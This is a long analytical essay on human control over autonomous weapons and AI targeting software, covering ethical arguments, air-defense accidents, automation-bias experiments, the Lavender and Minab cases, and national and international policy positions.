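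In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) make a principled argument for human control. They assume that autonomous weapons obey the laws of war at least as well as people do. But those laws permit soldiers to attack lawful targets without obliging them to. In the Spanish Civil War, for example, George Orwell chose not to shoot a half-dressed enemy running along the top of a trench, partly because the man was holding up his trousers with both hands. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that machines would use all the force the law allows, against every lawful target, all the time.

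Suppose human soldiers lawfully kill 900 enemies, spare another 100 they could lawfully have killed, and unlawfully kill 30 other people. Machines in their place kill all 1,000 enemies and unlawfully kill only five other people. The machines commit fewer unlawful killings, but they kill 75 more people in total.

Engineers might build some restraint into the weapons. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that this would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that states plan to do it. They also value the outcome staying open while a human can still decide, even if a soldier spares someone on a whim. This is less convincing, because a weapon that randomly spared one target in ten would also leave the outcome open, and nobody would call it humane. Orwell, unlike such a weapon, could see a reason not to shoot, and the argument for human control depends on that ability.

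Orwell also had to be present to spare the man holding up his trousers. An officer who had approved a class of targets the night before could not have done so. Shany and Shereshevsky therefore require that someone be able to intervene during the engagement, so they would reject much of what Wood allows.

They accept that other considerations could override their argument, particularly if machines did far better than people and greatly reduced the harm. Philosophers call this view threshold deontology, in which a duty holds until breaking it would prevent enough harm. Walker, writing in National Review, sets no such threshold and calls it "nonnegotiable" that AI must never have full autonomy over the decision to kill.

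Let *h* be the number of wrongful deaths with people in control and *m* the number without them. An army should remove people from control once *h* − *m*, the number of wrongful deaths this would prevent, exceeds some threshold *T*. In the conditional version, *T* is zero. Shany and Shereshevsky set a high threshold but give no figure, and Walker holds that no number of prevented deaths is enough. The table shows what follows if *h* is 100.

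| Wrongful deaths without people in control (*m*) | Conditional version | Standing version with a threshold | Standing version without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Keep people | Keep people | Keep people |
| 95 | Remove people | Keep people | Keep people |
| 10 | Remove people | Possibly remove people | Keep people |

If Amodei is right about reliability, we are now in the first row, where everyone who supports human control agrees. That makes it easy to overlook how much they disagree about what should happen as AI improves. Those who hold the conditional version will want to test the machines and change the rules, while those who hold the standing version will want rules that don't expire.

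### When a veto costs lives

Supporters of command automation object that a human veto leads to more deaths if the person is less accurate than the machine. Davidovic argued in 2022 that when a weapon works better without a person, it is very hard to justify keeping the person for safety's sake. People do make terrible mistakes. In 1994, American F-15 fighters enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. According to Cummings, one investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident.

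But a veto can only stop an attack. Suppose software would carry out 1,000 attacks, 20 of them wrongful, and a reviewer stops ten of the wrongful ones along with 50 lawful ones. The reviewer makes 60 mistakes, counting the ten wrongful attacks allowed, while the software alone would have made 20, but the number of wrongful attacks is halved. The veto causes deaths only if it stops or delays attacks that would have saved lives. That risk is serious when a rocket is on its way to a town, and usually smaller when a strike is planned over hours. In the 1994 case the fighter pilots made the decision to attack, and a machine with the power to veto it might have saved the helicopters.

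A human reviewer who is less accurate than the machine can still be worth keeping because, as Amoroso and Tamburrini point out, machines and people make different kinds of mistakes. Image-recognition systems have taken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, mistakes that a person would easily notice. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) similarly supports human oversight on the grounds that people can spot evidence that a system is mistaken or is working outside the area it was built for. For example, an officer may have just heard about a ceasefire that could make the software's whole target list out of date.

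Davidovic replies that testing tends to remove this advantage. If testers keep distrusting correct identifications whenever something that looks like a school bus is nearby, the developers may take the distracting object off the screen, and the testers will then agree with the software more often. The test results improve, but the reviewer now has less information for spotting the software's mistakes. If the reviewer in the earlier example stopped only two of the 20 wrongful attacks, the army would have most of the delay and little of the benefit. Davidovic calls this "pretend human control".

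If a veto causes more deaths than it prevents, the conditional version implies that the army should drop it. Someone who holds the standing version can often preserve human judgment by having an officer decide in advance what the machine may attack. When this does not work, the standing version leads to more deaths. Many countries accept a comparable loss of life when they forbid surgeons to take kidneys from the dead without consent, since patients die waiting for one. Accepting deaths to leave a decision with the right person is not absurd, but people who do so should say how many deaths would change their minds.

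### Whether control will erode

Those who reject AI weapons outright object instead that talk of human control will make the weapons respectable, and that the control itself will wear away once armies depend on them. Elke Schwarz, writing for the ICRC (2018), doubts that meaningful human control is enough to assure moral responsibility for the use of force. Even Amoroso and Tamburrini, who want such control, warn that ever faster offensive weapons could reduce supervision to a formality.

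The language has already changed. Wood notes that the UN talks now use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which he regards as a new version of the same idea. Hepworth and colleagues would replace "control" with "command". An opponent could see each change as a small step away from the original demand.

This is a good objection to loose promises of control, but outright rejection can erode too, as Google's abandoned pledge shows. The advantage of outright rejection is that people can more easily see when someone has broken a rule against all AI weapons than when control has stopped being meaningful. Amoroso and Tamburrini seek some of the same clarity through a default rule that a person must choose each target, perhaps from options that software suggests, unless states have agreed on an exception for a particular kind of weapon and use. A government that wanted less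 control would have to persuade other governments first.

A requirement for human control that applies only until machines are good enough is easier to erode than a permanent one, because anyone who wants to remove human control can claim that machines have reached that point. Cummings puts the burden of proof on manufacturers and the armed forces that buy from them, and wants them to meet international standards. Without such standards, the army that wanted the weapon would also decide whether it was good enough.

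### Whether the middle proves anything

The argument for human control does not depend on what other positions people hold. A sceptic may rightly say that lying between two extremes is no evidence of truth. If a new movement wanted machines to decide when to start wars, the middle of the debate would move, but the reasons for wanting a human judge would stay the same.

The argument also does not lead to a compromise on each system. By its standard, the officer who approves forty names unread acts wrongly, even though a ban on autonomous weapons alone would leave that approval lawful. A ship's automatic gun is permissible, although a ban on all AI weapons would forbid it if it used AI.

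The Modern War Institute calls meaningful human control a "loaded political concept" and notes that the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require it. Both points may be true without affecting the moral argument. The details still involve some compromise, as they do with speed limits, because no principle can determine whether a weapon may search for 20 minutes or 30.

### A rocket or an airliner

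Suppose an air-defense crew guards a town near an airport. Its radar picks up an object that will hit the town in 25 seconds. The system needs five seconds to work out the object's path, and an interceptor needs 12 to reach it, which leaves eight seconds to decide whether to fire. Calling air traffic control takes 20. If the crew waits for an officer's approval, a rocket may hit the town, but if the system fires automatically, it may one day shoot down an airliner.

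Suppose an object is either a rocket that would kill three people on average or an airliner carrying 150, and the interceptor never misses. If *p* is the probability that the object is the airliner, holding fire leads to 3(1 − *p*) deaths on average and firing leads to 150*p*. Firing therefore saves lives on average only if *p* is below 3/153, or about 2%.

Nobody can estimate *p* in eight seconds, but an officer can do a lot beforehand to lower it. The officer can have flights rerouted and restrict automatic fire to objects that follow a rocket's steep arc at speeds no airliner reaches. Davidovic describes a similar arrangement in the American navy's Aegis system, whose commanders choose among four levels of autonomy for different threats and areas. The crew's system could fire automatically at anything that flies like a rocket, but wait for approval before firing at anything that flies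 like an aircraft. Slower objects usually leave more time to decide. An object 50 km away flying at 250 meters per second, roughly the speed of a cruising airliner, takes 200 seconds to arrive.

Kate Devitt (2023) discusses this kind of advance authorization for events too fast for people, and compares it to a contract made beforehand. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it for defenses such as Iron Dome, provided a person supervises and can abort. With eight seconds left, a crew member may still be able to stop a shot that looks wrong. If the crew does nothing, a system that needs their approval will not fire, while a system that only lets them veto will. The officer should therefore choose the veto for rockets and approval for aircraft.

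The conditional and standing versions both permit this arrangement. Orwell's kind of mercy does not apply, because a rocket has no one inside to spare. The two versions differ over who should set the limits. Under the conditional version, software would decide when to reroute flights and switch on automatic fire if it became better than officers at making those decisions. Under the standing version, an officer would still have to decide whether protecting the town is worth the remaining danger to the passengers.

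A low-flying cruise missile is harder, because it can fly at about the speed of an airliner and may not show up on radar until it is close. At 10 km it is 40 seconds from the town. The system needs 17 of those seconds, which leaves the officer 23, barely enough for the call to air traffic control. If nobody answers, the system will fire or hold according to a choice the officer had to make before the object appeared.

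## Whether people can exercise the control asked of them

The officer guarding the town near the airport had at most 23 seconds to find out whether a low-flying object was a missile or an airliner. Crews in real wars have had more time and still fired on the wrong aircraft. If people rarely catch a machine's mistakes, or their own, a rule that keeps them in control will achieve less than intended. The evidence comes from air defense accidents, experiments, and two recent wars in which software proposed large numbers of targets.

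### Opposite mistakes in air defense

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. After learning that the aircraft might be a threat, the captain had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire. His crew told him it was an F-14 fighter descending toward the ship. The airliner was climbing and sending a civilian identification signal, and the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded both. The Navy's investigators concluded that Aegis had worked properly and that stress had probably led the crew to distort the data to fit the attack they expected.

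Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, count this as *algorithm aversion*, the reverse of automation bias, in which people reject a machine's output even when it is right. The label fits only roughly, because the sailors may have misread the machine rather than disbelieved it. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so sailors had to compare readings on a smaller display to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

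American Patriot crews made the opposite mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. One crew had 60 seconds to decide whether a fast-approaching dot was a friendly bomber or an Iraqi missile, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). They fired and killed two British airmen in a Tornado. The transponder that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had failed. The British inquiry also blamed the Patriot's "wide classification criteria" for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars (The Register, 2004). The American inquiry concluded that the crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement, according to the Pentagon's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), which, if correct, means that following them more strictly would not have saved the airmen.

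In April another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command center all mistook the jet for an incoming missile. A second opinion is worth little if both people rely on the same faulty information. Two reviewers who each miss half of all mistakes would together miss only a quarter if their errors were unrelated, but half if they always missed the same ones.

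The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US defense secretary, found that the Patriots had operated largely automatically and that "operators were trained to trust the system's software", according to MIT Technology Review. The batteries also had little or no contact with the radar planes tracking friendly aircraft. The board still called the Patriot's performance against missiles a "substantial success", SpaceNews reported. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that 18% of engagements hit friendly aircraft, which is consistent with two out of eleven.

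Even very accurate software can produce a share like that. Suppose 10,000 friendly aircraft and ten enemy missiles cross a battery's radar. The software recognizes every missile but also mistakes one friendly aircraft in 5,000 for a missile, so two of its twelve alarms are false. To do better than the software, the crew would have to pick out those two within a minute each, even though five out of six alarms are correct.

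Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that crews in this position have set a poor precedent. They catalogued 28 air-defense systems with automated features and studied well-known failures, including Iran's shooting down of a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020. According to Bode's (2021) summary, decades of developing, testing and using such systems have "incrementally diminished" meaningful human control in some situations. Governments often cite air defense as proof that automatic weapons can be under control, but if they count an operator with a minute to decide and a misleading screen as being in control, they have set a low standard for later weapons.

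This warning about the operator at the console is fair, but it doesn't refute the idea that a captain can exercise control by checking the area before switching the system on. The Patriot cases show that such control requires someone to know where friendly aircraft are flying and to get that information to the batteries.

### Experiments with right and wrong advice

Researchers cannot tell from accidents how common automation bias is, because nobody records the occasions when an operator rightly ignored a machine, but they can count those occasions in experiments.

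*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports the largest experiment on a military task, which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds for each image. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random. The instructions described some advisers as thoroughly tested and others as still in testing.

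People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered the factual questions about AI correctly, so hardly any were experts. The answers date from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

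Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They analyzed errors only in the easier rounds, where a careful look at the image was enough to find the answer.

| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
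| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of rounds analyzed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, share of rounds analyzed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

On this evidence, the cadets were about half as likely as the public to follow a machine into error. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training and AI education may be the reason. But the cadets were also much better at the task. The public's practice score of 52% was hardly better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but they could not adjust for everything that distinguishes people who choose a military academy. Cadets are also not yet officers, and their answers in a survey put no one's life at risk.

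Kahn and colleagues conclude from the last row of the table that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice, which is probably an overstatement. They say the analysis covers rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but it includes too many rounds for that. There were 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have had AI advice of any kind. The analysis includes 516. It therefore seems to count cadets who agreed with the AI from the start as having rejected its advice.

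*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much greater deference. Participants had to tell enemy combatants from civilians in uncertain images and decide whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decisions. Whether the robot was physically present or on a screen made no difference, though participants trusted the most humanlike version modestly more than the least humanlike one.

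Random advice makes people who judge better than chance less accurate. Suppose someone judges 70 of 100 cases correctly, the robot disagrees with half of all the answers, and the person switches to the robot's answer in two thirds of those disagreements. The robot disagrees with 35 of the correct answers, and the person abandons about 23 of them. It also disagrees with 15 of the wrong answers, and the person corrects ten. The number of correct answers falls from 70 to about 57.

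The results of the two experiments probably differ so much because the cadets could check the aircraft against a guide, while Holbrook's participants had little except a fading impression. People seem to resist wrong advice more easily when they can check it against something. An officer who sees only a name and a score has as little to check the advice against as Holbrook's participants did.

People can also be wary of a machine when the question is openly moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military decisions, participants received ethical advice from either a robot or a human. None of those advised by the robot reported following it blindly, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But people's stated reasons are weak evidence of what influenced them. Also, few targeting decisions look like moral dilemmas to the person making them, who usually has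 to judge a factual question such as whether a building is a barracks.

People may get worse at catching software's mistakes as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose one system gets 100 of 1,000 targets wrong and reviewers catch half of the mistakes, leaving 50. A better system gets only 40 wrong, but its reviewers have come to trust it and catch only a tenth, leaving 36. The army is still better off with the second system, but its reviewers remove four mistakes instead of 50, so it would be wrong to count on them as the main safeguard.

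### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known claims about hurried review in war concern Lavender, software that the Israeli army used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. They come from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham that relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and that its list of potential targets at one point had as many as 37,000 names. They also said the army knew the system was right only about 90% of the time, and that they spent seconds on each name, mostly confirming that the person was a man. Fortune (2024), which summarized these claims, could not verify them. Longreads (2024) quotes a passage from the investigation in which one officer describes spending about "20 seconds" on each target and serving as a "rubber stamp".

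The army denies much of this. It rejects "outright" the claim that its AI tools served a policy of killing tens of thousands of people, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). It also says analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of each target, as The Conversation reports, and its software only helps to manage intelligence. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the early reports that operators had only seconds were "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike.

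Both sides agree that the army used software to process intelligence on suspects and that a person was supposed to approve each target. The 20 seconds, the 10% error rate and the length of the list remain allegations, though several insiders made them. The army's denial mostly concerns what its rules required, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be true, because the rules could have required officers to examine each target independently even if they didn't have time to do it.

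If the officers are right, the check was too limited as well as too short. Confirming that a target is a man would catch a woman whom the software had listed by mistake, but not a male baker whose phone records resemble a militant's. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, suggests that automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue all contributed to such shallow reviews. Reducing automation bias would not address the other two causes, which depend on how commanders set quotas and shifts.

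### The time a review takes

The alleged figures show why the number of targets matters. Suppose an officer reviews 1,000 targets at 20 seconds each, which takes about 5.6 hours without a break. If 100 of the targets are wrong and the officer catches a fifth of them, 80 remain. At the reported peak of 37,000 names, the same review would take about 206 hours, and a 10% error rate would mean 3,700 people were wrongly on the list.

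More time for each target soon requires more people:

| Time per target | Review time for 1,000 targets | Reviewers needed in a ten-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 33 hours | 4 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 17 |

Seventeen reviewers are few for an army that can strike 1,000 targets in a day. An army that spends only 20 seconds reviewing each target has therefore usually chosen to do so, at least when it plans its strikes in advance.

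It is harder to say how many mistakes the extra time would catch. The fifth in this example is invented, and there appears to be no published experiment on how the share of mistakes reviewers catch grows with the time they have. Recorded error rates for targeting software have also exceeded 10%. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. These figures are out of date because Maven has changed a great deal, but they illustrate how a reviewer's workload depends on conditions that may change from one day to the next.

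### The school in Minab

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces hit 13,000 targets in the first month of the 2026 war in Iran, and *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence. He was judging from outside, and the Pentagon has not published review times.

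The best-documented failure is the bombing of the school in Minab. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that military investigators had provisionally found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. By June, the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base, according to Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November, so most of what the public knows about how the mistake happened comes from unnamed officials.

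Accounts of AI's role in the Iran school strike differ. In Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former officers and people familiar with the campaign blame human analysts. The school's site was part of a Revolutionary Guard compound that had probably been on a target list for years. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search would have turned up the school. Reviewers would normally have rechecked the target in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

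In September, Bloomberg described an unpublished Pentagon inquiry into the strike on an Iranian school in Minab. The inquiry found outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). That headline overstates AI's role, since AI was one factor among several. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision, but that is his opinion rather than a finding.

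These accounts may be compatible. If a military database still listed the school as a Guard facility, software using that database would have proposed the school as a target, and a reviewer checking the same database would have found nothing wrong. The reviewer would have been in the same position as the Patriot operators who confirmed one another's mistake.

Three sources told CNN that the targeting platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If the sources are right, people were wrong both to accept the software's recommendation and to dismiss its warnings. They would have shown automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, and algorithm aversion, or trusting it too little, in the same decision.

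The closest thing to an official public finding comes from a UN fact-finding mission that reported in September. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the neighboring base had hit the school by accident. This is compatible with the reports of old intelligence, because planners can deliberately target a building and be wrong about what it is. Reasonable grounds are a lower standard than the proof a criminal court would require.

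Minab is a poor example of a rushed decision about a single target, because reviewers had a day or more and the building could not move. The length of the target list may have mattered, since a reviewer with thousands of other targets is less likely to compare old and new photographs of one compound. Nobody has yet published the records that would confirm this.

There is little other evidence on whether targeting software has made strikes more or less careful overall. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied the early use of military AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after the United States introduced it. The study found no sign that the software reduced harm. Other changes in the campaign could explain the rise, but the armed forces that promised greater precision have not published figures to support that promise.

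### Measures to improve checking

Armies usually propose training first, and it has the best experimental support. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public, although their skill and their reasons for joining could also explain the difference. The content of the training matters too. The Patriot operators were trained to trust the software, and Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introduction to AI could increase people's trust in it.

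Telling people how far to trust a system also has some effect. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had been thoroughly tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. For comparable members of the public, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. In this experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Relying on such descriptions would help the cadets if they were accurate, but would mislead them if a manufacturer exaggerated its testing.

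According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and the most effective designs make people verify the output independently. Talbert similarly proposes hiding the software's confidence score until an analyst has recorded a judgment. But recording a judgment first is not enough by itself. Holbrook's participants had already made their own decisions, and most of the time they abandoned them when the robot disagreed.

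After Minab, Central Command and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarizes another Bloomberg report. The software can now flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and help analysts tell whether a building is in civilian use. It also draws on more public information, which might have revealed the school. But it still cannot correct the official databases, and there is no public evidence yet that the changes have prevented a wrongful strike. If CNN's sources are right that officials ignored earlier warnings, the new ones need to be harder to ignore. For example, the software could prevent anyone from scheduling a strike on a fixed target until someone has confirmed a recent image of it.

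The evidence for minimum review times and caps on the number of targets is much weaker, because researchers have hardly tested either. Participants in the aircraft experiments had either seven or ten seconds, but the images also varied in how much they hid, so the results cannot isolate the effect of time. The Minab strike suggests that a long interval beforehand does not help if nobody uses it to look for new information.

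A daily cap on the number of targets approved would protect the time people have to review each one. If an army decides that a proper review takes ten minutes and has ten reviewers working ten hours a day, it can review 600 targets a day. A cap at that number would require commanders who want 1,000 strikes a day to find more reviewers, whereas without a cap, reviewers have less time for each target whenever the software finds more. A cap would be dangerous in defending against incoming missiles, but it suits strikes that an army has spent weeks planning.

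Armies could test all these measures by planting known mistakes among the real targets and measuring what share the reviewers catch, as airport security services do with images of weapons in luggage. They could also measure how that share changes when reviewers have more time. The system would have to withdraw every planted target before anyone could strike it.

The other way to find out is to investigate after the strike. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". Hudson proposes a compulsory pause and an independent audit after grave harm to civilians. The United States had been building up some of the staff this would need. According to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), the Pentagon began a program in 2022 that called for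 mapping where civilians were before an attack, but the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the program would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm, though they had worked in or near it and no comparison exists to test their claim.

The investigation of Minab shows how slowly an army can learn even when it has the evidence. Cohen reported for CNN that two standard assessments had indicated within a week that the United States was responsible. Commanders then put off ordering the third assessment for months. In that assessment, analysts review all the satellite images and other intelligence to establish what happened.

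## How states have written human control into rules

No treaty requires an army to give its reviewers ten minutes for each target, or to keep a way of calling off a weapon after launch. The laws of war protect civilians whatever the means of attack, but they don't specify what a person must know or do when a machine selects the target. Some governments have written their own policies, and the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have spent 12 years discussing a common rule. According to *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office, Secretary-General António Guterres recommended in 2023 that states agree by 2026 on a binding ban on weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the law. In November 2026 the parties instead gave themselves until the end of 2028 to write a text that may not be legally binding.

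### The American directive

The best-known national policy is Directive 3000.09, which the US Defense Department issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. Its main requirement is that weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains that American diplomats want the level to vary with the system, the mission and even the function a single weapon is performing. An anti-drone system in a dangerous area might need less human input at the moment of firing than a loitering munition over a city.

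The directive is more exact about who must approve a weapon. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree before a new autonomous weapon enters formal development. The weapon must pass a second review before troops receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. It must also finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions.

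Several kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected.
- Supervised defenses that protect crewed ships and bases, or uncrewed vehicles, against objects such as missiles.
- Weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

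The exemption for defensive weapons makes sense when a missile is seconds away, but Patriot air defense crews who trusted their software have killed friendly airmen. The exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, but the Patriot presumably had both before those deaths.

The directive does not cover systems that aren't weapons, such as software that only produces a list of targets. It therefore gives little guidance to an officer who approves forty names from such a list. The directive is also only department policy, so the defense secretary could change it without asking Congress. The secretary's January memorandum created a board to waive rules that slow the adoption of AI.

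### The Senate committee's draft

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to put much of this into law through its draft of the annual defense bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the provisions. Two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced most of the language, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

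The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds more specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control if it fails. The system would have to give them enough data to monitor it and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The military would also have to log failures, unintended behavior and near misses in a central database. AI could not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though it could still help choose targets for one.

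Read literally, the requirement for a way to end an operation would exclude munitions like the Harpy, which operators cannot recall after launch. The committee probably did not mean the requirement to cover every weapon, because it also urged the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Much would depend on how officials applied the text. The draft assigns the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that the weapons work against an adapting enemy, but the Pentagon had just proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

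These requirements are in a committee draft and will become law only if both houses pass the same text and the president signs it.

### China's five conditions

China speaks of human control more readily than the United States does, and would ban some autonomous weapons outright. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) sets out the definition in a Chinese working paper from 2022. A weapon falls under the ban if it meets five conditions:

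1. It is lethal.
2. It is fully autonomous, so that no person can intervene.
3. Nobody can terminate it.
4. Its effects are indiscriminate.
5. It evolves in ways that people do not control.

The ban applies only to weapons that meet all five conditions. For example, it would not cover a drone that hunts people across a city for a week, attacks anyone who resembles a fighter, and keeps learning in ways its makers cannot predict, as long as its operator has a working off switch. The switch means that the drone does not meet the third condition.

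The fourth condition narrows the ban even further. The laws of war already forbid weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, so any weapon that meets all five conditions is unlawful today. China's ban would confirm this but would prohibit almost no weapons that states can now lawfully use.

Weapons outside the ban would need "appropriate" human involvement. The Lieber Institute reads this as closer to supervision by a person on the loop than to human approval of each attack. This second tier could still matter a great deal if states agreed on strict requirements for it. China supports a binding agreement only "when conditions are ripe", meaning after states have agreed on definitions and scope, and its own definition makes it harder for states to agree on those.

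### The Red Cross model

The Red Cross also combines a ban with restrictions, but its ban would cover any autonomous weapon that either targets people or has effects the user cannot adequately understand and predict. It would ban the drone in the last example on both grounds, with or without the off switch.

All other autonomous weapons would face limits on their targets, on how long and how widely they may operate, and on the scale of their attacks. The limit on targets is the most distinctive. The Red Cross would allow these weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, which remain military wherever they go. This would rule out attacks on objects like bridges and schools, which can become lawful targets because of how the enemy uses them but become civilian again when the soldiers leave.

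In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of a September session, the Red Cross's delegate argues that this limit makes a weapon much less likely to hit an object that is civilian when it strikes. A target profile can describe a tank's shape, but it cannot show that troops left a school yesterday.

Under this limit, the weapons could not attack many lawful targets. Soldiers often travel in ordinary vans and pickup trucks, which are military targets only while soldiers are using them. A country under invasion might find this limit harder to accept than any rule about off switches, though it could still attack these vehicles with weapons that a person aims.

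### Russia and the Europeans

Russia opposes new binding rules. It holds that existing law already governs autonomous weapons and that the UN talks must balance humanitarian concerns against defense needs, Jurist reports.

The Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026) compares the general position shared by the European Union's members with what individual governments want. The members agree that people must make decisions about lethal force and remain accountable for them. They also support a two-part model that bans weapons nobody could use lawfully and regulates the rest. This ban is narrower than the Red Cross's because it might allow an accurate weapon that targets soldiers.

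Germany has promoted the model most consistently and wants the ban to be legally binding. France supports it too, but distinguishes "fully autonomous" weapons, which operate outside human control and a responsible chain of command, from "partially autonomous" ones. It would accept partially autonomous weapons if people exercise enough control throughout the weapon's life, including when they program it and define where it may operate. This would allow a good deal of autonomy after launch.

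Britain's position is closer to that of the United States. It says it has no weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement" and does not intend to develop any. But Britain did not join the group of about 40 states, including France and Germany, that declared in September 2025 that the UN draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

| State | Standard it prefers | What it would ban | New binding agreement |
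|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Nothing beyond existing law | Opposes |
| Russia | Existing law | Nothing beyond existing law | Opposes |
| China | Meaningful human control, with "appropriate" involvement outside the ban | Weapons that meet all five conditions | Later, once states agree on definitions |
| Germany | Human control at all times, to a degree that depends on context | Weapons that cannot comply with the law | Supports |
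| France | Sufficient control over the weapon's whole life | Weapons outside human control and the chain of command | Supports |
| Britain | Context-appropriate human involvement | Opposes weapons without such involvement | Had not backed negotiations by May 2026 |

The EU's AI Act does not apply to military systems, but the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint weapons research, makes meaningful human control over lethal decisions a condition of its grants. Companies that want the money must comply even without a treaty. Enforcing the condition may be difficult because European programs rely heavily on American software and components.

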